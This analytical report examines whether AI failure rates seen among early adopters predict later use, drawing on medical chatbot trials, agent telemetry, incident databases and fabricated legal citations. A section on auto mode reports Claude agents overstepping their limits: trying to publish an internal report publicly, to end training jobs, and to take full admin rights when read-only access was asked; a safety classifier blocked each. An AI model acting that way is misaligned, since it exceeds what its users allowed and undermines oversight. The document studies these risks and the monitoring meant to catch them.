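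One version used the model Gemini 2.0 Flash with few special instructions and mostly let users decide what to mention. The other four drew out more information, either by asking set questions or by keeping the conversation going for longer. The researchers measured accuracy by checking whether the system's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that people reported receiving from a health professional. Accuracy was on average about 28% higher for the four versions that sought more information. Versions that followed the standard questions doctors learn in training reached 78%, and those that chose their own questions reached 72%, a difference that could be due to chance.

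According to Breda and colleagues, all the major consumer chatbots still left it to the user to lead the conversation. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) similarly found that when people asked about their own health, the ordinary chatbot in its comparison rarely began by asking for more details. If that is typical, early results from users who take the time to give a full history could look much better than later results from people who type one line.

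The Fitbit study also includes a rare check on whether early users resemble a wider population. The researchers recruited 1,509 people through a general survey company, and the system's top five suggestions included the reported diagnosis in 72.6% of their cases, compared with 77.7% for the Fitbit users. A fall of only five points is encouraging because the two groups had markedly different illnesses. But the survey group described their symptoms in a structured survey instead of a conversation, which would have removed much of the difficulty that the UK participants had.

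Selection also occurred within the Fitbit group. About 40,000 people enrolled, 13,917 completed a conversation, and 1,228 supplied a usable diagnosis. For the part of the study that doctors scored, the researchers excluded conversations in which the user wrote fewer than ten words in total and those that a model judged impossible to assess. These exclusions were reasonable for comparing diagnoses, but they removed the people who had communicated least successfully with the system.

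A smaller study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer model under closer supervision. Google's AMIE system, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, interviewed 100 patients at a Boston clinic before an urgent appointment in 2025. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases.

The study only accepted patients whose main language was English, who had a single complaint that clinic staff had judged not to be an emergency, and who had a laptop or other device larger than a phone. It excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. A doctor watched every conversation live and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. No doctor had to stop a conversation, which is reassuring about use under these conditions but is weak evidence about people who consult a chatbot alone.

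Both Google studies scored the system's list of diagnoses, not what patients concluded from it. They suggest that interviewing can reduce the loss of information during the conversation, but they leave open whether people have become any better at choosing among the suggestions, the step where more was lost in the UK trial. Veeva lists a registered trial in China, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, whose design could help answer this question. It compares members of the public using the DeepSeek model with others using a search engine, with the model alone and with doctors.

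### Why new customer-support agents gained the most

Inexperienced workers can benefit more from AI than experts do. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant followed customers' text chats and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

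Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant performed about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

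The design avoids some of the problems with the Claude data. The company, not the agents, decided when the assistant arrived, so the results do not depend on which agents were keen to try it. The outcomes came from company records, and nobody had to judge an agent's expertise from the same chat used to judge the result.

The setting also differed from the medical trial in ways that could explain why novices did so well. The agents answered questions about one company's products, and many problems recurred. Gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom seen but the assistant had enough examples to learn from. Each UK participant faced an unfamiliar medical problem and had no earlier cases of their own to compare it with.

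The assistant's developers had also trained it for this job, using past support chats and what the best agents did in them, so it could pass some of those agents' skill on to beginners. It read the customer's messages itself, so a new agent did not have to work out what to tell it, whereas participants in the medical trial did and often left out something important.

New agents also had more help catching mistakes. They had some training, their managers coached them, and they read each suggestion before the customer saw it. Customers could object if an answer did not work, or ask to speak to a manager. A member of the public who misreads medical advice from a chatbot may have nobody to point out the mistake.

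Brynjolfsson and his co-authors did not test these differences separately, so their study cannot show how much each one contributed. They estimated how much support agents improved with AI, whereas Anthropic's Claude Code study compared how often people succeeded with it. Suppose a new agent resolves 2 issues an hour alone and 2.6 with the assistant, while a veteran resolves 3 either way. The new agent gains more but still resolves fewer issues. A forecast of the failure rate after wider release depends on how well newcomers do with the system, not on how much they improve.

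If such results encouraged a company to let the assistant answer customers directly, those results would no longer show how often customers receive wrong answers, because no agent would read the replies first.

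## Stakes and supervision in early agent use

How much harm an AI agent's errors cause depends on what the agent can change and who checks its work. Much of what researchers know about both comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026).

### A million tool calls

The study randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers who build Claude into their own products. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as reading a file, running a program or sending a message. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most.

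A Claude model read each call in context and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant the action would have no bad consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant it could do substantial harm. Autonomy was low if the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and high if it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

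| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting code that steals access keys, disguised as ordinary development | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most actions were low-risk. About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, like restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

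These figures support the idea that early use of agents has been cautious, but they are rough. Anthropic gave the model no fixed criteria for each score and treats the scores as a way to compare actions. Cryptocurrency trading received a low risk score even though a bad trade can lose money permanently, which is a reason not to treat the scores as more than comparisons. Anthropic also could not tell whether the trades were real. It believes that many of the riskiest-looking calls, including apparent data thefts, were security tests. If so, real use was safer than the scores suggest.

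The figure for human involvement has errors in both directions. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, the model was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes classified a transcript as involving a human when none was involved. For instance, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. The company therefore regards its estimates as an upper bound. But a customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

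Anthropic also had to judge each call on its own because it could not reliably link a customer's calls into sessions. If an agent reads a list of customers and then uploads a file, each action is ordinary, but together they might be a serious leak.

Counting calls also gives more weight to long tasks. Suppose an agent does nine coding tasks of 100 calls each and one refund that takes two calls, one of them an irreversible payment. Only about 0.1% of its calls are irreversible, but one task in ten includes an irreversible call. The 0.8% in Anthropic's sample is about 8,000 calls, and nobody knows how many tasks they belong to.

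The study covers only one provider, but Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, found an even stronger concentration in software development across the wider market. *How are AI agents used?* examines 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other programs. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads.

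Stein cautions that downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, but the trend suggests that agents are gaining more power to act. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work like editing files, but tools for financial transactions are also growing fast.

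### Why software is a forgiving place to start

Programmers had ways to catch mistakes long before they had AI agents. They write tests to check that their code gives the right results, use version control to undo bad changes, and usually try out and review changes before customers see them. Anthropic points out that these practices make it easier to trust an agent and to catch its mistakes, while in law, medicine or finance, checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

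Tests catch errors even when the user is careless. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of tasks, tests reveal 80% of those errors, and the user notices half of the rest. Then 1% of tasks end in an uncaught failure. If the same agent and user move to work that has no tests, the rate rises to 5%. A failure rate measured on software tasks could therefore be several times too low for work without tests, even if the agent is just as accurate and its users just as attentive.

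Mistakes in software are easy to undo only while the work stays in development. An agent that can change a live system can do damage that version control will not reverse. Stein cites incidents in which agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Early records from programmers working on private copies of their code would provide little evidence about such incidents.

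### A purchase with nothing to test

Buying and selling is a good example of work without such checks. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes an experiment in which the company's staff let Claude agents trade their belongings for them. Each volunteer told Claude in an interview what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then made deals with one another in Slack, a workplace chat program, and the volunteers exchanged the goods.

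Some volunteers' agents ran on Opus, a stronger model, and others' ran on Haiku, a weaker one. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that Haiku users got clearly worse prices. But both groups rated the fairness of their deals almost the same, with averages of 4.06 for Haiku users and 4.05 for Opus users. Of 28 people who had used both models in different runs, 11 preferred the Haiku run.

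The owners didn't notice their agents' worse deals because nothing appeared to go wrong. If an agent sells a bicycle for $60 when a better negotiator would have got $80, the sale still goes through and the owner gets the money. There is no correct price to check the result against, and the owner never sees the deal another agent would have made. The owner also can't simply undo the sale, because the bicycle now belongs to a colleague who may not want to give it back.

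Only the researchers could see the loss, because they had run the same market with different models. In ordinary use, such a loss would not appear in any record of failures. The stakes here were small, but an agent that negotiated a lease or chose a pension could cost its user far more in the same way.

### How closely early users supervise

Data from Claude Code only partly fit the usual picture of early adopters watching a new system closely. At the time of the February study, the program asked users to approve each action by default, but they could choose to approve everything in advance. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

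Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible because someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

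An interruption doesn't always mean someone has caught an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stopped Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they stopped Claude to add context or correct it in about 3% of turns.

The users with the most sessions were also unusually active. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. They may have trusted the agent more from the start, in which case the rise in auto-approval partly reflects which users stayed rather than how users changed over time.

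Human involvement also falls as the work gets harder. Among calls from Anthropic's customers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run). Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who allow more independence. Claude partly makes up for this by asking for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks in Claude Code as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

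Other companies seem to have supervised their agents more closely. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those who had deployed agents let them take no more than about ten steps before a person stepped in. If companies relax such limits as they gain confidence, the early record will cover agents that were more restricted than the ones people use later.

Even close supervision may not catch much. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. If each decision had two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so going along with the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But an expert who adopts the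 agent's preference this often provides little independent check.

Early adopters may also produce more than they can check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents. Later adopters are likely to run fewer agents per person, at least at first, so they may find it easier to read all the output, even if they understand less of it.

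### Early users who take more risks

Some early users give agents enough access to do serious damage. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes three incidents among the company's own staff, whose sessions run in auto mode. In this mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action and can block it, so the user does not have to approve every one.

In one incident, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked all three actions.

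These users know Claude better than almost anyone, and mistakes in their work could do harm. The classifier caught the errors, so a record of harm would list no failures. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the feature, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

Impatience with approvals can also lead experts to take risks. According to Anthropic, engineers at the payroll company Gusto were so tired of permission requests that they were moving towards switching the checks off altogether. The company adopted auto mode to prevent this, and auto mode's classifier has since blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, though some of those blocks may have been false alarms. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, research agents work overnight with nobody watching, and people review the finished code in the morning before it goes into use.

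On 14 August, auto mode, in which a classifier does most of the checking, became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic made the change partly because auto mode had caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its tests. The rates were 89% and 13.6%, according to Hightower (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI engineering. People who joined before the change started by approving each action unless they changed the setting. New users will supervise less than those users did at first, but fewer of the agent's errors may get through. The February figures on auto-approval therefore can't be used to predict how closely new users will watch the agent.

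### Which industries adopted first

Official surveys do not show AI spreading from low-stakes industries to high-stakes ones, a pattern that would make early failure rates come mainly from places where errors matter little. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 33.9% of businesses in finance and insurance were using AI in early May 2026. The only sector it mentions with a higher rate is information, which includes software publishers, at 39.7%. The national rate was 19.8%, and the rate in retail, where many errors would do little harm, was about 14%.

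Health care also keeps pace with other sectors in using AI. Kent Applied, a consultancy, tabulated the Census Bureau's data in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In the survey to 1 November, 25.3% of businesses in health care and social assistance used AI, compared with 25.0% of all businesses. The bureau reworded its question in October, so these figures are not strictly comparable with those from May. Within the sector, nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care. Their residents are often frail, and the early record contains relatively little about them.

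A bank can use AI without using it for loan decisions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that businesses with AI used it most often for sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and least often for production, distribution and sourcing. Two thirds used it only to help people do tasks. About 10% of businesses responded to the survey, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the results suggest that stakes may rise mainly because firms that already use AI start using it for different tasks. A forecast based only on which industries will adopt AI next would miss that change.

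The clearer difference between early and later adopters is size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated that by early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. A large firm can assign someone to test a system before others rely on it, but in a firm of six people, the person who uses the AI may be the only one able to check it.

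*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that younger and more productive firms use AI more. Productive firms may well be better at checking AI's work, but young firms may have fewer procedures for it, so the result does not clearly show whether the firms that use AI more check it better or worse than others.

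### Which hospitals test AI before relying on it

Hospital data measure the capacity to check AI more directly. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of US hospitals about software that calculates a patient's risk of a future event. Its most common use is to predict risks for inpatients, such as the onset of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This software is not an agent, since it produces a score and staff decide what to do, but hospitals have used it long enough to show which of them check AI.

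A hospital has good reason to test such a model on its own patients, because they may differ from those in the developer's data. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 71% had tested all or most. The breakdown by type of hospital appears to count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models.

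| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI in 2024 | Share of users that tested accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% |
| Non-profit | 80% | 72% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% |

In most of these comparisons, the hospitals that have been slower to adopt AI are also less likely to test it. This matters for forecasts because the slower hospitals make up most of those yet to adopt it. If the rates in the table apply to the hospitals that answered the survey, independent hospitals made up about 11% of those using predictive AI but more than half of those not yet using it. If the remaining hospitals all adopted it and each type of hospital tested as often as its current users do, about 56% of the new users would test their models, compared with about 72% of current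 users.

Money and technical skill probably explain part of the gap. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* summarises a *Health Affairs* analysis of 2023 data, which found that local testing was more common in hospitals with higher profit margins and in those that built their own tools. Hospitals in the same system can also share the work. The survey counted a test on data from anywhere in the system, so a small rural hospital could report a test that mostly involved patients at a large urban one.

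Late adopters do not always test less. For-profit hospitals adopted predictive AI more slowly than non-profit hospitals but were more likely to test it. The gap in testing can also change as adopters gain experience. Among hospitals in systems, the share that tested for accuracy rose from 66% in 2023 to 76% in 2024. Among independent hospitals, it went from 44% to 41%, while the share using the software grew from 31% to 37%. The newest independent adopters may have tested least, but a three-point difference among so few hospitals could be chance.

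Chang and colleagues measured whether hospitals tested their models, not how many patients were harmed. An untested model may still work well at the hospital that uses it, and staff may ignore the results of a test. But if a model works badly at an independent hospital, the staff are less likely to find out.

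## Which failures are noticed and recorded

A failure enters a public record only if someone notices it, works out that an AI system was involved and reports it, and the record's keeper accepts the report. The chance of a failure being recorded is the product of the chances at each of these four steps. If each chance were one in two, the record would contain one failure in 16.

### From a failure to a report

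Experts are more likely to notice an error, but the setting matters too. A programmer may learn of a bug within minutes from a failed test, whereas the Haiku users in Project Deal had no way to see that their agents were getting worse prices.

People who notice that something has gone wrong may not connect it with AI. A patient who gets worse after following a chatbot's advice may blame the illness, and a customer with a wrong bill may not know that an AI agent prepared it. Beginners may assume they asked the question badly.

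Programmers are used to filing bug reports. A lawyer who finds an invented case in her draft will probably delete it and tell nobody, and a beginner who gives up after one bad session may never report anything. High stakes can make reporting more or less likely, since an injury may prompt an investigation but also gives the people responsible a reason to keep quiet.

These differences can make reports fall while failures rise. Suppose the experts in the earlier invented example report a third of the errors they notice, and the novices report a tenth.

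| Out of 1,000 tasks | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 150 |
| Errors the user notices | 45 | 60 |
| Errors the user reports | 15 | 6 |

As experts' share of tasks falls from 80% to 20%, reports drop from 13.2 per 1,000 tasks to 7.8, but the share of tasks with an error rises from 7% to 13% and uncaught failures more than triple. A developer who looked only at the reports would think the system was improving. The drop in reports depends on how readily novices report errors. If they reported a quarter of the errors they noticed, both groups would send 15 reports per 1,000 tasks, and the overall rate would stay the same.

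### What AI incident databases collect

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures and misuse. It held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Members of the public and specialists submit the reports, which are mostly news articles.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out what editors should accept. An incident is an alleged harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors do not decide whether each allegation is true, and they treat several articles about one event as a single incident. A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't qualify if nobody relied on it. Careful experts reject wrong answers, so their use of a system will add few incidents to the database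 even when the system makes many errors.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a similar monitor based on news from around the world, with AI-generated explanations of why each event counts as an incident or a hazard. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database and doesn't gather its own events.

Incident collections built from news reports reflect what journalists choose to cover. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that such collections are more likely to include sudden, alarming events and court cases than slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they also over-represent incidents from large companies in the English-speaking world.

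Journalists' interest can also change as a technology spreads. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention to AI brings in more reports, but that individual incidents may get less coverage once AI becomes routine. A shopping agent that orders hundreds of unwanted items might make the news the first time it happens, but probably not the fiftieth. This bias would make early use look worse than later use, which is the reverse of the usual concern about early adopters.

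Developers have much fuller data on their own systems, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders can't analyse reports that stay inside a company.

### Why a count is not a rate

Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, which also requires the number of uses. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a count can rise because people use AI more, because they report more of its failures, or because each use has become more harmful. It recommends estimating harm and use separately for a precisely defined group.

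In their example, the group is conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the harm is a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the researchers estimated that these entries described 2 cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

Of the 12 entries, six concerned individual people and three described safety tests. Most of the total probably came from the other three, which each summarised many cases. One of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. When a company publishes such a figure, the count can rise by thousands even if chatbots behave as they did the year before.

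Researchers can sometimes divide incident counts by a measure of use. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses miles driven in California. For deepfakes, it has to estimate use from the popularity of open-source projects on GitHub.

### Fabricated citations in court

A chatbot's error in a court filing can be recorded even if the person who filed it never noticed, because other people check the filing. Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and chatbots sometimes invent decisions or misquote real ones. An opponent has good reason to look up the citations, and a judge or clerk may do so too.

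Opposing lawyers do not always catch or report fake citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges found at least three apparently fictitious cases in a brief and asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised them. Law Sites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* reports that a California court refused to award legal fees to a lawyer who had neither detected nor reported an opponent's fake citations.

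Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that by late November Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction.

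A fake citation gets into Charlotin's database only if a court discusses it in a decision and Charlotin learns of that decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) notes that most US cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely appear on the legal research service Westlaw. Searches can also fail without warning. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian reports that an automatic alert they had set up for these cases stopped working when a research service reworded its notice about fake citations. Anyone relying on the alert would have seen a sudden fall in cases.

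### Lawyers and people representing themselves

Most of the recorded US cases involve people without a lawyer. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed Charlotin's US entries in October 2025. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted them again a year later. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gives worldwide figures from one tracker. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK collection, which he describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

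| Collection | Self-represented | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| US, October 2025 (Pfefferkorn) | 160 | 114 |
| US, October 2026 (Vaquill) | 885 | 587 |
| Worldwide, April 2026 | 803 | 509 |
| UK, October 2026 (Lee) | 64 | 18 |

The other 18 UK entries are mixed or unclear. In the United States, the self-represented share of these two groups barely changed, from 58% in 2025 to 60% in 2026, although the number of entries grew more than fivefold.

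Self-represented people are badly placed to catch the errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?* that people without lawyers lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

Among the lawyers, Pfefferkorn found that 50.4% of the 129 firms and public bodies involved were solo practices and 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Solo and small practices dominate the US legal profession, so they would account for many cases even if they were as careful as everyone else. They may also have nobody else to read a brief before it goes to court. If a colleague at a large firm finds a fake citation before filing, the AI has made the same error, but no court records it.

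### Why the counts rose and then fell

Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving a lawyer for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to mid-October. Some of the jump in 2025 may have occurred because Charlotin had started looking. But Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), based on its own analysis of court opinions, also found a sevenfold increase that year. Judges and opponents had probably also become more alert to fake citations.

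The worldwide count has since fallen, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports 117 for the fourth quarter as of 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

That may be right, but newer models have not always produced fewer false citations. Liu and her co-authors gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. About 25% of citations were false with early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested. Later models are now available, so the test doesn't contradict Charlotin's explanation for 2026.

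Delay in recording cases could account for part of the fall. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. It now includes about 1,630 cases decided by that date, an estimate based on the later quarterly figures that assumes an even pace of decisions through the second quarter. Charlotin must therefore have added about 175 of these cases after 17 May, and may yet add more to the most recent quarters.

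The errors may also have become harder to find. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations. An opponent can quickly discover that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real one to find that it doesn't support the argument. Software has trouble with subtle errors too, and in Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with search tools found only 52.8% of wrong page references. If AI tools now make fewer crude errors and more subtle ones, recorded cases could fall even if uncaught failures don't.

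### How many filings used AI?

Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so it is unclear whether that is reassuring.

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented US cases of AI hallucinations with roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, or one in 41,000. Clio warns that the true number of false citations is almost certainly higher because some go undetected. The 40 million also include cases in which nobody used AI. If people used AI in 5% of them, the rate among those cases would be about one in 2,100. If courts also caught only a tenth of the false citations, it would be about one in 210.

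In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 200 federal civil complaints (the documents that open cases) from each year. The detector found AI-generated text in 1.0% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

Between 2024 and 2025, the share of complaints with AI text tripled while recorded US cases involving lawyers rose about 15-fold. At face value, these figures imply that the failure rate per AI-assisted filing rose about fivefold. But closer checking could produce the same figures, and the 2024 share is based on seven complaints. The sample also contains too few self-represented people, because lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of the documents in the source archive. Someone who uses AI to polish a complaint may not have used it to look for earlier cases.

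The same gap prevents a comparison of lawyers with people representing themselves. In the 2025 fiscal year, 16.8% of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners involved a self-represented party. If that share held for all US courts, and both groups used AI equally often and were equally likely to be caught, self-represented people would have about 7.5 times the lawyers' rate of false citations per use of AI. But if they used AI 7.5 times as often as lawyers, the two rates would be the same. Lee says his UK figures do not establish comparative rates of error either.

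### How reports of side effects change after launch

Drug-safety specialists have long worked with voluntary reports and no reliable count of users. Under a special programme in Japan, manufacturers' representatives regularly visit hospitals and clinics to collect reports of side effects during most new drugs' first six months on the market. In *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015) studied 5,967 reported reactions to five drugs made by their employer, Chugai.

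Shipments generally grew over the drugs' first two years, but for three of the five the number of reports peaked within six months. For all five, a larger share of reactions was reported to the company within two weeks during the programme than in the following six months. Reports of serious reactions were more common relative to reports of mild ones after the programme ended. Matsuda and colleagues suggest that doctors are more likely to report serious reactions than mild ones. The visits may have prompted them to mention mild reactions that they would not otherwise have reported.

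The study had no comparison drug without the programme, and the mix of patients may also have changed. Doctors sometimes give a new drug to their sickest patients first, but that should have made serious reactions more common at the beginning. They were less common, which favours the explanation based on reporting.

AI systems often get closer attention during a pilot than afterwards. Suppose users encounter 10 serious and 90 minor failures a month in both periods. While a support team asks for feedback every week, users report 8 of the serious failures and 45 of the minor ones. After the team stops asking, they report 6 and 9. Total reports fall from 53 to 15, and the serious share rises from 15% to 40%. Although the failure rate has not changed, a manager looking at the total might conclude that the system had become safer, while one looking at the serious share might conclude that it had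 become more dangerous.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

Laws that require reports could reduce dependence on journalists and volunteers, but the two US state laws that Mengesha and colleagues describe are narrow. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, cover only a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. These companies must report catastrophic harms, security breaches and events in which people lose control of an AI system. Neither law requires the reports to be public.

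Neither law would normally cover a false citation, bad advice about a headache or an agent's deletion of one firm's customer records. Hospitals and law firms that only use the models have no duty to report under either law, although their staff are often the first to see a failure.

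## Medical treatments after they spread beyond their first users

Medicine has much better records than AI of what happens when a technology reaches people unlike its first users. In a clinical trial, researchers record who the patients were, who treated them and how many came to harm. Once the treatment spreads, hospital and insurance records show what happened to later patients, whether or not anybody filed a report. The treatment also stays nearly the same. A tablet has the same contents ten years after the trial, so if its side effects become more common, the cause probably lies in the patients, the doctors or how side effects are counted. AI developers can rarely compare early and later users of the same product, because they keep updating their models.

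### Surgeons chosen for their skill

In a carotid endarterectomy, a surgeon opens an artery in the neck and removes the fatty deposits narrowing it, to lower the patient's risk of a stroke. The operation can also cause a stroke or kill the patient, so its value depends on how safely the surgeon operates. Two large North American trials, NASCET in patients with symptoms and ACAS in patients without them, showed that the operation could help.

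Both trials admitted only institutions that had demonstrated excellent results. *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials* (Rothwell, 2006) reports that ACAS initially rejected 40% of the surgeons who applied, and later barred some of those it had accepted because their patients did badly. Rothwell attributes much of the benefit of surgery in ACAS to the resulting low operative risk.

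Wennberg and colleagues (1998) then counted deaths among 113,300 patients who had the operation in 1992 and 1993 under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65.

| Patients | Died within 30 days |
|---|---|
| ACAS trial | 0.1% |
| NASCET trial | 0.6% |
| Medicare, at the 86 hospitals that took part in the trials | 1.4% |
| Medicare, at other hospitals that did many of these operations | 1.7% |
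| Medicare, at other hospitals that did an average number | 1.9% |
| Medicare, at other hospitals that did few | 2.5% |

Mortality was 1.3 percentage points higher among Medicare patients at average-volume hospitals outside the trials than among patients in NASCET. Medicare patients at the trial hospitals fell in between, with mortality 0.8 points higher than in NASCET. Compared with ACAS, mortality was 1.8 points higher at the average-volume hospitals and 1.3 points higher among Medicare patients at the trial hospitals. More than half of either gap would therefore have remained even if every Medicare patient had gone to a trial hospital.

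The difference between hospitals probably reflects the quality of care. After statistical adjustment, patients at trial hospitals had a 25% lower risk of death than those at average-volume hospitals and a 43% lower risk than those at low-volume ones. The raw reductions were almost the same, 26% and 44%, so the factors in the adjustment explain very little of the gap. Compared with high-volume hospitals, the adjusted reduction was only 15%, and its confidence interval extends to zero.

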